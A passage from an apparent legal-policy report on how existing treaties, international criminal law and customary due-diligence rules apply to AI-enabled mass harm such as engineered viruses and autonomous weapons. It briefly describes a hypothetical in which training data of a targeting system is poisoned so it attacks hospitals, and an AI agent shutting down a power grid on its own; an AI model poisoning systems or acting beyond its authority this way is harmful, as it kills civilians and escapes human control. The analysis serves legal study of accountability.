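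She expected the effect to be greatest in countries between stable democracy and harsh dictatorship. People in stable democracies usually have their rights already, and people under a dictator risk too much by protesting. Her findings on torture fit this expectation. Joining the convention made little difference on average but was associated with improvement in partly democratic countries. To deal with selection, she used predictors of ratification, such as how many of a country's neighbours had ratified. This is better than a plain comparison, but it works only if the neighbours' choices don't affect torture in some other way.

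*Justice Lost* finds little evidence that human rights law reforms the worst abusers. This is compatible with Simmons's theory, because the worst abusers tend to lack independent courts and free campaigners.

Her mechanism could work quite well for enforcing a ban on AI-enabled mass harm against a ministry or company in an open country. A campaign group could sue over a dangerous release, and an employee could warn a newspaper about it. The mechanism would have done very little against Biopreparat, the secret Soviet germ weapons network, whose scientists could hardly have sued the government.

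### Reciprocity in war

When an army breaks the laws of war, the victim is another army that can respond, a source of pressure that human rights law lacks. The American political scientist James Morrow tested how much this matters. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Adam Chilton's New Rambler review of Morrow's later book, describes data on every war between states from 1899 to 1991. Morrow split each war into pairs of opponents, such as Japan and the United States, and scored both sides on nine issues, including prisoners and civilians.

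Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to follow it, while ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. When both opponents had ratified, each side's conduct depended more closely on the other's. Chilton explains that joint ratification made both restraint and retaliation more likely. A treaty therefore helps while both sides keep it, but may speed up the collapse once one side breaks it. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), Morrow argues more generally that international law works only so far as the parties can enforce it on themselves.

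Compliance also varied by issue, and it was worse where individual soldiers had more scope to break the rules. In 1940, a soldier could shoot a prisoner without orders, but he couldn't start a gas war alone. If AI gives small groups abilities that only governments used to have, they could carry out some forms of mass killing on their own, which would make bans on those forms harder to uphold.

*Covenants without the Sword*, a 2006 article by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, examined civilian killings in wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that parties to the relevant treaties killed fewer civilians. This is partly compatible with Morrow's more hopeful result, because he expected law to work through reciprocity. Reciprocity protects civilians poorly, since an army that kills the enemy's civilians in revenge adds to the victims.

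The selection problem affects both studies. Many of Morrow's pairs also come from the two world wars, so his data contain fewer independent cases than pairs.

### Do treaties ask for enough?

Defenders of international law often quote the American lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law". In a 1996 article, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance was high but questioned whether this showed that treaties change what states do. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If two countries each plan to build 1,500 missiles and sign a treaty that allows each of them 2,000, both will comply without changing their plans.

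They argued that deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement. They were replying to Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had argued that states usually break treaties because of unclear wording or a lack of means to comply, and that help and discussion work better than punishment. Both explanations are probably true of some treaties. A poor country may fail to inspect its laboratories because it has no inspectors, and a rich country with plenty of inspectors may still hide a weapons programme from them.

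A shallow ban, which forbids only what states already have no wish to do, can still be worth having. If a future government were tempted to release an engineered virus, a promise not to do so would already be in place. But the treaty would then be deep, because it would require that government to act against its wishes, and Downs and his colleagues would expect it to fail without enforcement.

### Did outlawing war reduce conquest?

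The boldest statistical claim for an unenforced ban concerns the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928. In *The Internationalists* (2017), Hathaway and Scott Shapiro counted conquests since 1816. Before the Pact, the average state had about a 1.3% chance of losing territory to conquest in any year, equivalent to roughly one loss every 75 years. After 1948 the chance fell below 0.2%, or about one loss every 600 years. They argue that the Pact began this change by making conquest unlawful, so a conqueror could no longer expect other governments to recognise its title to the land.

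The decline is large, but its cause is uncertain. The Pact applied to almost every state at once, so there is no good comparison group. The figures also improve only after the Second World War, when nuclear weapons, American alliances and growing trade gave states other reasons not to invade their neighbours. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that it took two decades and a world war to build institutions around the new rule. If they are right, the Pact is evidence that a ban can help bring about enforcement, but it doesn't show that a ban works without enforcement.

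*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) collected new data on attempts at conquest and found that only attempts to take whole countries had become rare, with four cases, including Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Attempts to take part of a country remained much more common than earlier scholars had thought. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small area and hoped nobody would fight over it. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) adds that the value of the land explains few of these attempts, which often stem from the career incentives of military officers.

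According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman takes the same view of the decades since 1945 in his book *Taking Territory*. Others still give the norm more credit. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Tanisha Fazal attributes the sudden drop in conquest after the Second World War to a norm against it.

The two sets of figures are mostly compatible, because Hathaway and Shapiro's totals depend heavily on large conquests, which did decline. But Altman's data suggest that states adapted to the rule by staying below the level that would provoke a response. Governments might treat a ban on AI attacks the same way, for example by shutting down a neighbour's grid for an hour rather than a week. That would still greatly reduce mass harm, because the week-long blackout is the one that kills large numbers of people.

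### When one violation is too many

Almost all this research concerns conduct that is common enough to count, such as torture or tariffs. If, to use invented numbers, a ban cut the yearly chance of a deliberately released AI-made epidemic from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one release over thirty years would fall from 26% to 14%. The most likely outcome would be no release with or without the ban, so nobody looking back could tell whether it had worked. Yet the ban would be well worth having, because over a century it would reduce the chance of a release from 63% to 39%.

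The lack of statistical proof that treaties work without enforcement is a weak reason to reject a ban on AI-enabled mass harm. If a ban were adopted, thirty years without an incident would also be a weak reason to rely on it.

The mechanisms behind the more encouraging findings don't carry over easily to AI-enabled mass harm either. In trade, an exporter soon notices an unlawful tariff and complains, and both countries want to keep trading afterwards. In war, an army can respond to a violation in kind. Reciprocity can't work if a single attack destroys the victim's ability to respond, and even a surviving victim would gain nothing useful by releasing an engineered virus in return. These studies also measure how states behave, so they provide little evidence about what a private person with a laboratory would do.

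The research is more useful as a warning about what governments do after they sign. Hathaway's explanation for empty promises would fit an unverified AI ban well. The danger would be greatest if governments signed instead of taking costly practical measures, such as making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. A ban that required each government to adopt those measures by a fixed date would be harder to use as a substitute for them, because outsiders can check for a law far more easily than for a secret laboratory.

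## Which AI-enabled mass harms do existing treaties already forbid?

Governments need new bans only for harms that existing treaties don't already prohibit, and those treaties cover more than one might expect. The main treaties on germ weapons, poison gas, genocide and the conduct of war don't mention artificial intelligence, but most of their bans cover its use anyway because they prohibit a purpose or a result, whatever the method.

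### Germs and poisons

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, a state may develop or keep germs or toxins only if their type and quantity fit a peaceful purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, allows a laboratory to keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not hundreds of kilograms, even if its director says the anthrax is for vaccine work.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to a germ regardless of where it came from or how somebody made it. A list of forbidden germs would have covered only those the drafters had heard of. If a government uses a language model to design a virus that has never existed in nature, and makes it as a weapon, it breaks the convention just as the Soviet Union did with anthrax.

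The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise counts any chemical whose toxic effects can kill or injure as a weapon, unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had set their drug-discovery software to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that seemed to be new. The researchers made none of them. A government that made one of the new molecules for war would break the convention, but inspectors might never find it, because they rely partly on lists of known chemicals to decide which factories to visit.

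The criterion is harder to apply to an AI model, because outsiders can't judge its purpose by quantity. A tonne of anthrax would be suspicious because vaccine research doesn't need that much, whereas the same model may be able to design viruses for both gene therapy and killing. On a natural reading, Article I doesn't cover the model itself, because it deals with germs, toxins and the means of delivering them. A government that used the model to design a germ weapon would still be in breach if design counts as developing the weapon. The convention doesn't mention research, and lawyers disagree about where research ends and development begins.

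The two conventions also differ on helping others. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to give biological weapons to anyone, but its wider ban on assistance mentions only help to states and international organisations. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids helping anyone at all. So a government that passed a model's advice on making nerve gas to terrorists would clearly break the chemical convention, but it would have more room to dispute a breach of the biological one if the advice was about making a virus. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that efforts to strengthen the convention must cover the full range of threats, including those that AI makes possible.

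### Attacks on civilians in war

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the main treaty rules on attacks in wars between states. The rule of distinction allows an army to aim only at fighters and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both rules are also customary law, so they bind the United States and other countries that never joined the Protocol.

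The rules of distinction and proportionality apply whether a person or a machine picks the target. If an autonomous weapon can't tell fighters from civilians in a particular town, the army may not use it there. But proportionality depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, so a high death toll doesn't by itself prove a violation. In principle, an army could kill a great many civilians over a long campaign of individually defensible strikes without breaking either rule.

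In its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), the ICC prosecutor's office also counts a cyber operation as an attack if it causes, or could have caused, death, injury or physical damage. For example, if someone deletes data that a power plant needs and civilians die in the long blackout that follows, the office could charge this as a war crime. The office takes no position on operations that only stop computers from working or delete a list of pensioners, but these matter less for mass harm because by definition they kill nobody.

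Article 36 of the Protocol comes closest to requiring a safety test. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. But the state reviews its own weapon and doesn't have to publish the result. The duty doesn't cover a commercial chatbot that a terrorist misuses. A review also covers only the version tested, and a weapon that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. A careful army would review it again, but the Protocol doesn't specify how large a software update must be before the weapon counts as new and needs another review.

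### Are autonomous weapons illegal already?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think that existing law already bans them and that a new treaty would only make the ban explicit. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell calls fully autonomous weapons "inherently unlawful". She means weapons that can search for targets nobody had identified at launch and can change their behaviour as they learn. She argues that the law must treat such a weapon as one that may kill indiscriminately, because even its programmers can't foresee whom it will select. It might also attack where nobody had a right to use force.

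O'Connell has a further objection to the weapons, which would hold even if better engineering made them predictable. Commanders have a legal duty to oversee their operations, and she thinks human dignity requires a person with a conscience to be present at the decision to kill. In her view these principles come from natural law, so states can't remove them by treaty or reinterpretation. She still supports an explicit ban, and warns that confusion about what the law requires makes violations more likely.

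The American government is quoted as arguing that autonomous technology could reduce the risk to civilians, and that states should encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it. Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean manual control of the weapon.

The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. O'Connell's argument is strong against a weapon that roams a city for weeks and revises its own idea of a target, but weak against a system that an army has tested thoroughly, stopped from learning and pointed at incoming missiles over open sea. The American argument is weak for the first kind of weapon, because a technology that could spare civilians doesn't make every weapon built with it accurate. Apart from the argument about conscience, whether existing law forbids a weapon seems to depend on the weapon and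 where it is used.

General principles alone probably won't produce a clear ban on armed drones, since they didn't produce one even on nuclear weapons, which can destroy cities. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but it couldn't decide whether this was still true for a state whose survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote settled the wording.

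### When mass killing is an international crime

The Genocide Convention and the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), apply to killing by any means. In December 2025, the ICC prosecutor issued a final policy on cyber-enabled crimes. According to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*, the policy treats the Rome Statute as "technology-neutral", so a prosecutor has to prove the same elements whatever tool the accused used. The policy doesn't expand the court's jurisdiction, and it leaves ordinary hacking and fraud to national courts. When it was issued, no publicly known ICC case focused on cyber-enabled crimes.

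The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the court, had complained that the draft didn't deal sufficiently with opaque or partly autonomous AI systems. The final policy recognises the need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), but judges would still have to decide how they do.

Each of the main crimes also has a threshold that excludes some mass killing. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group, such as an ethnic or religious one. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor accepted in its draft that someone could commit genocide by using cyber attacks to cut off a group's water, electricity or medical care, but it thought genocide carried out mainly by such means was unlikely for now.

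Killing can be a crime against humanity in peacetime, but only if it is "part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population" that furthers the policy of a state or an organisation. Under the draft, a hacker group or a company could count as such an organisation if it has enough resources, but people acting randomly on their own do not.

A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict. Members of the International Criminal Court added the use of biological weapons to its list of war crimes only in 2017, and the court can't prosecute that crime if it was committed by nationals of a member that hasn't accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory.

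The court can act if the accused is a citizen of a member state or if part of the crime happened in one. The draft gives the example of someone who, during a war, disables a hospital's computers from another country to kill patients. The court could act if either country were a member. An American engineer who did this from California to a hospital in France could therefore face the court, even though the United States isn't a member.

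There is still no general treaty dedicated to crimes against humanity, as the Genocide Convention is to genocide. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*, governments will meet to negotiate one for three weeks in 2028 and another three in 2029. International Law Blog's *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* (2026) reports that they have already proposed many amendments to the draft, including a monitoring mechanism. A preparatory committee will consider the compiled text in April 2027. The draft takes its definition from the Rome Statute, so it will not cover a lone attacker unless the negotiators change that definition.

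### Who would be guilty?

A prosecutor can't try a machine and must connect a person to the crime. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) examines the possible connections using four hypothetical scenarios.

In one scenario, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the data that trains an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy's weapons then strike civilians. The specialist could be guilty as a direct perpetrator because he used the weapon as a tool, even though he neither built nor launched it. A general who ordered his staff to send a weapon against civilians would be guilty too, because the Rome Statute covers people who order crimes as well as those who carry them out.

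The law is less clear when a commander knowingly accepts a risk of harming civilians but doesn't want to harm them, which lawyers call recklessness. Suppose a general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city, although he knows that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. The Yugoslavia tribunal might have convicted him, because it treated recklessness as enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. The ICC might acquit him, because Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and the court has read this strictly.

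His knowledge may also depend on whether the judges consider a single strike or the whole campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that the weapon picks a wrong target in 2% of strikes. A mistake is unlikely in any one strike, but the chance of at least one in 500 strikes is more than 99.99%. The prosecutor would want the judges to consider the whole campaign, and the defence only the strike on the school. Even if the prosecutor won that argument, the general could reply that expecting errors is different from directing an attack at civilians.

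Builders of AI systems are more likely to face charges of encouraging or assisting a crime. Coco imagines a software engineer who designs a social media algorithm to amplify calls for violence against a minority. If mobs then attack the minority, the engineer could be guilty of instigation, provided the posts substantially influenced the attackers. He could be guilty even without knowing who the attackers would be. But if they had already fully decided to attack, he did not instigate the crime.

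In the last scenario, an intelligence officer oversees a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government uses it to round them up. The officer knew the system was biased and could be misused, but thought national security justified using it. Under the Rome Statute, a person is guilty of assisting a crime only if he acts "for the purpose of facilitating" it, which the officer arguably didn't. Other international courts have required only that the person knew he was assisting a crime. The same difference could decide whether an AI company's staff are guilty when a customer commits atrocities with their product.

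Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute makes it easier to charge a supplier. A supplier who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose need only know that the group intends to commit it. Coco gives the example of a technology firm that keeps maintaining an AI system for a client it knows is planning crimes. The ICC can try only people, so the defendant would be an executive or employee rather than the firm. According to extracts from the final policy in the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025), the office may also formally warn companies that they seem to be involved. An executive who carried on after such a warning would find it hard to claim ignorance.

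Command responsibility applies when soldiers misuse an AI system, but probably not when the system fails without anyone misusing it. The doctrine has a lower mental standard, since a military commander can be guilty if he "should have known" that his subordinates were committing crimes and he failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. But it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a weapon is not a subordinate and can't form criminal intent.

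### What the treaties miss

Four gaps remain:

1. Making or releasing a model. None of these treaties forbids a company to train or publish a model merely because it could help an attacker. Publication might amount to assistance if the company wanted the attack to happen, or perhaps if it knew that one would. Knowing that some stranger might misuse the model is probably not enough.
2. Recklessness without intent. People who see a serious risk and carry on can escape conviction at the ICC for most crimes. People who are merely careless are safer still, since negligence is generally not enough for an international crime.
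3. Harm that no person intended. If an AI agent shuts down a power grid on its own, there may be no crime for anybody to have assisted. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, requires its parties to outlaw hacking, but only when someone does it intentionally.
4. Private attackers in peacetime. The weapons conventions impose duties on states, the law of war needs a war, and crimes against humanity need a state or an organisation behind them.

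Some scholars hope to close the third gap with a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal, under which members of a criminal plan are also liable for foreseeable crimes outside it. Coco doubts that this works, because a person still has to commit the further crime. He suggests that governments consider lowering the mental standard. He also reports Christine Carpenter's proposal for strict liability in "ultrahazardous" AI attacks. Under strict liability, a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent or carelessness.

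One objection to extending existing international crimes to cover recklessness is that states deliberately set a high threshold for them. A war crime conviction puts a person in the same category as people who planned massacres, and an engineer who skipped a test doesn't belong there. A separate offence of reckless release, with a lighter sentence, would better meet this objection. Victims of an army's weapon may also still have a claim against the state when nobody in the army is guilty.

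### The pathogen case, step by step

The table shows what treaties forbid when someone uses AI to make a dangerous virus. In the table, the government has joined the Biological Weapons Convention and wants a weapon, and the private person works alone in peacetime.

| Act | By a government | By a private person |
|---|---|---|
| Training or publishing a capable model | Not banned as such, though it may be part of a banned weapons project | Not banned |
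| Designing the virus with the model | Banned if design counts as development | Not banned directly |
| Making and keeping the virus | Banned | Not banned directly |
| Releasing it to kill people | Banned | An offence that many states have agreed to punish, and genocide if the person means to destroy a protected group |

A government bound by the Biological Weapons Convention breaches it as soon as it starts developing a virus as a weapon, even if nobody has fallen ill. The convention has bound its original members since March 1975, but it creates no crimes for individuals. If a government's scientists made such a virus and stored it, the state would be in breach, but the scientists would not necessarily have committed an international crime.

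The 1997 Terrorist Bombings Convention is the treaty most relevant to a private person releasing germs in an attack. It covers devices that spread germs as well as explosives, if the attacker uses them in places such as public buildings or transport systems and means to kill or seriously injure people. Its parties must make such attacks a crime and prosecute or extradite suspects. The convention generally doesn't apply if the attack takes place in one country, the attacker and victims are all nationals of that country, and the attacker is still there.

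Genocide is the one core ICC crime that a person could plausibly commit alone. Under the court's official definition, the killing normally has to be part of a wider pattern of similar acts, but an act that could destroy the targeted group by itself also counts. Releasing an engineered virus might qualify. However, an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, whoever they are, does not intend to destroy a particular group, so his plan might not count as genocide even if it were more destructive.

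If he finds a partner, he could commit a crime sooner. The Genocide Convention makes conspiracy punishable, so two people commit a punishable act as soon as they agree to wipe out an ethnic group with a virus. The Rome Statute has no general crime of conspiracy, so the ICC would have to wait until they took a substantial step towards the killing. If they belonged to a group as large and well funded as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, releasing the virus could also be a crime against humanity, because the group might count as an organisation with a policy of attacking civilians.

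The company that supplied the model would probably not have broken any of these treaties' rules, and its executives would be hard to convict at the ICC unless they wanted to help the attackers. They would be at greater legal risk if the company ran the model on its own servers, learned that a particular group was planning an attack and kept answering its questions. A company that had published the model for anyone to download could no longer cut off the group's access.

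The legality of almost everything a lone virus maker does before releasing the virus depends on national law. Ordering the genetic material, following an AI model's instructions and keeping the finished virus at home could be a crime in one country but not in another.

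## What does customary law require of states where dangerous AI is built?

Customary international law limits how lax a country's laws may be when people in other countries would be harmed as a result, even if that country has signed no treaty on AI.

### How lawyers prove a custom

A lawyer who claims that a custom exists must prove both a general practice and its acceptance as law. The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) require separate evidence for each and call a belief about the law that no practice supports "mere aspiration".

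It would be hard to show that customary law already obliges governments to license powerful AI models. Custom requires a general practice, but some governments regulate these models and others largely leave them alone. AI companies' safety policies can't fill the gap, since only states and sometimes international organisations make custom. States must also follow the practice because they believe international law requires it. A government's restriction on a profitable company is better evidence of that belief when it goes against the government's own interests. But governments that regulate AI usually give public safety as their reason, not a duty under international law.

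A customary ban is even harder to prove, because the practice consists of not doing something. No government has admitted releasing an AI-designed virus, but a lawyer arguing that a ban exists would also have to show that governments hold back because they believe the law requires it.

A lawyer would do better to argue that an old rule, the general duty not to harm other countries, covers harm done with AI. The UN's experts allow some cautious deduction from broader customs that states already accept.

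### How the no-harm rule developed

Under the no-harm rule of customary international law, a state has a duty to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states. The rule grew partly out of a dispute over a warship built by a private company. In 1862 a shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy in the American Civil War. American diplomats warned the British government what the ship was for, but officials hesitated and it sailed. It captured or destroyed more than sixty merchant ships.

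In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for failing to use due diligence over the *Alabama* and other raiders. The International Law Commission (2001) recounts that Britain had defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The arbitrators objected that this ignored a government's duty to change its laws when they are too weak. The case doesn't by itself prove a custom, because Britain and the United States had agreed beforehand on the rules the arbitrators applied.

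Lawyers usually trace the no-harm rule to the *Trail Smelter* case. Sulphur dioxide from a private smelter in British Columbia was drifting into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and set limits on how the smelter could operate.

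In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice applied a related duty to a more hostile act, the laying of sea mines. Two British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain never proved who laid the mines. But the judges found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's coastal lookouts noticing, and they held Albania responsible because it had known of the danger and warned no one. They didn't presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but they let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by inference because a victim can't go there and investigate. Albania didn't pay compensation until the 1990s.

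The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, brought the rules together in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Under Article 3, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across a border, or at least to minimise the risk. "Significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The duty covers both a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster, so it could apply to a small chance that an AI system will disable another country's hospitals.

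The articles aren't binding in themselves and matter mainly as evidence of what custom requires. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, notes that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them. The United Nations page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

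In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The International Court of Justice held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to notify Argentina in time, but Argentina couldn't prove that the mill caused unlawful pollution. The mill stayed open, and Argentina got only a declaration that Uruguay had breached that duty.

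The court went further in its unanimous climate opinion of July 2025. It advised that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm also protects the global climate, even though countless private emitters in every country contribute to the damage. A state can break this duty by failing to regulate companies. The opinion is advisory and concerns the environment, but if a government must regulate its oil companies, it presumably also owes its neighbours some duty over a private laboratory that makes dangerous viruses.

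### What due diligence demands

Due diligence is a standard of effort, so a state that took every reasonable precaution hasn't broken the rule even if a disaster follows. The cases and the Commission's articles suggest four main duties:

- Assess. A government has to find out which activities are dangerous, and keep checking. The International Law Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. An AI model might become dangerous in much the same way when its users connect it to new tools.
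- Regulate. It has to adopt adequate laws and enforce them against private companies. After a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in 1986 poisoned the Rhine, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate the industry adequately.
- Notify. It has to tell the states at risk before a hazardous activity begins, and immediately in an emergency.
- Cooperate. It has to consult those states and share information with them, though they don't get a veto.

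The standard is stricter when the danger is greater. In the climate opinion, the judges called for a "stringent" standard because the threat is grave. They also considered what each state can afford, so a rich country has to do more than a poor one. By the same reasoning, a rich country whose companies train models that can help design viruses probably needs more than a voluntary code, although no court has said how much more.

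In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) apply these duties to AI. They argue that even the slightest chance of error calls for the utmost care where a failure could be disastrous, as in a system that controls a nuclear plant. They propose impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation.

The no-harm rule doesn't ban dangerous AI. The Commission's articles cover activities that international law allows, and neglecting the duty of prevention doesn't make the activity itself unlawful. A country could therefore break the rule by supervising a company badly, while the company's work remained legal.

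Customary law also does not make a state automatically liable for harm its companies cause, and no treaty does so for AI. Chesterman contrasts custom with the 1972 Space Liability Convention, under which a country that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it does on the ground, however careful the country was.

### What does a state have to know?

Due diligence can't require a state to prevent a danger it could not have foreseen. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. From then on, the state must use all means reasonably available to it, and a state with more influence over the likely perpetrators must do more. Serbia had armed and financed the Bosnian Serb forces, and its leaders did nothing to stop the massacre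 at Srebrenica, although they had information beforehand that should have alarmed them.

Suppose a foreign army rents an AI service to locate members of a minority, and the government of the country where the provider is based sees credible reports that the army plans to exterminate them. The government couldn't lawfully wait for the first massacre. If it had the power to make the provider cut off the army's access, it would have to do so.

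The duties in *Corfu Channel* and the no-harm rule have tests of their own. Coco and Dias distinguish them by what the state must know:

| | *Corfu Channel* duty | No-harm rule | Duty to prevent genocide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state knew or should have known | That someone was using its territory to violate another state's rights | That an activity carried a risk of significant harm abroad | That there was a serious risk of genocide |
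| What it must do | Take reasonable steps to stop the act | Assess, regulate, notify and cooperate | Use all means reasonably available |
| When it is in breach | Once the act happens | Disputed, but failing to assess or notify can be a breach without any harm | Once genocide happens |

The International Law Commission describes risk under the no-harm rule as the possible harm that a "properly informed observer" saw or ought to have seen. A government therefore can't escape its duty by choosing not to look for risks, and as monitoring improves, there is more that it ought to have seen.

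Coco and Dias argue that a state should know that an AI system may fail outside the conditions it was trained for, because researchers have documented such failures well. That is a good reason to make companies test their systems. But almost all software fails sometimes, so if this general knowledge were enough to put a state at fault, states would be at fault for nearly every accident. A warning about a particular system should count for much more.

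### Does the rule reach harm done through software?

The Commission's articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude disputes over economic policy, such as one over a rise in interest rates that hurts a neighbour. It also excluded harm that depends on someone's later decision. In its example, the articles cover the risk that stored weapons explode by accident, but not a later decision to go to war with them.

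If a virus made with AI leaks from a laboratory and crosses a border, the case resembles the exploding weapons store, and the no-harm rule very probably applies. If someone abroad follows a model's instructions and releases a virus on purpose, that person's decision comes between the model and the harm, so the case is more like going to war with the stored weapons. An AI agent that shuts down a foreign power grid on its own falls between the two, because no human decides to attack and people die of cold, but what crosses the border is computer instructions rather than something physical like smoke.

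Coco and Dias think the physical limit was a practical choice by the Commission, not part of the custom. They point out that the rule's early cases concerned weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda, long before governments worried much about the environment. They also list examples of non-physical harm, such as lost revenue and anxiety about nuclear accidents, but these are rather thin, since the one about revenue relies on a single judge's separate opinion. A ban on mass harm doesn't need them, because people freezing in a blackout suffer physical harm, and the only question is whether its cause may be digital.

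Governments disagree about whether customary law requires due diligence in cyberspace. Coco and Dias cite Finland, France and the Netherlands, which accept it as a legal duty or principle. But in 2021 the United States said it hadn't found the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation, and Britain likewise doubted that there was a specific customary rule for cyberspace. Both countries host leading AI developers, so their doubts seriously weaken the claim that states generally accept the duty. If a custom forms, a state that has objected persistently from the start may not be bound by it.

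### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make a bolder claim, that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity, but enough of them take the danger seriously that states can't ignore it.
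2. Under the precautionary principle, a state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action against serious or irreversible damage.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that come from private companies or from no human at all.
4. International courts and UN experts have already read precaution into that duty when the threat is environmental.
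5. States must therefore assess the risk from AI and adopt laws to license and supervise its development.

The case for precaution is easy to understand when waiting for proof could be fatal. Druzin and colleagues quote Vanuatu's UN ambassador, who said of climate change in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They also answer the objection that regulation would give up assured benefits to avoid a speculative danger. Even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability.

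Authorities are divided on whether precaution is customary law. A World Trade Organization panel said in 2006 that the debate was still open, while in 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" towards making precaution custom. The International Court of Justice refused in *Pulp Mills* to treat precaution as shifting the burden of proof. In its climate opinion, the court used precaution as a guide to applying other rules but didn't declare it an independent custom. Some scholars also think the principle applies only to the environment.

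Precaution has stronger legal support as part of due diligence than as a separate rule. The Seabed Disputes Chamber held that a state fails in its duty of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". That may well require governments to investigate AI, but it doesn't necessarily require them to stop companies from building it.

The right-to-life cases are also weaker than they look. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* relies on European judgments about dangerous activities, including one about a Turkish rubbish tip where a methane explosion killed 39 people in 1993. An expert report had specifically warned the authorities that such an explosion could happen there, but nobody has a comparable account of how an AI system would cause extinction. The article also cites *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising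 seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The islanders won on other grounds but lost on the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them.

Another obstacle is disagreement over whether a state owes human rights duties to people outside its territory. Druzin and colleagues cite an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that a state can owe such duties to people harmed abroad by activities on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in April 2024, when it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. The United States denies that the UN's main civil rights treaty protects people outside its territory, and China has never ratified that treaty.

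The argument is strongest for a modest duty to assess the risk of mass death and have some law to control it. A government that did neither would find it hard to claim it was protecting its own people's lives. Druzin and his co-authors leave the details of regulation to others, which is sensible because their sources don't show what a safety law would have to contain.

### Public conscience and the law of war

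Some people who want to ban autonomous weapons rely on the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the 1899 Hague conference. Under its modern wording, civilians and combatants in wartime situations that no treaty covers remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

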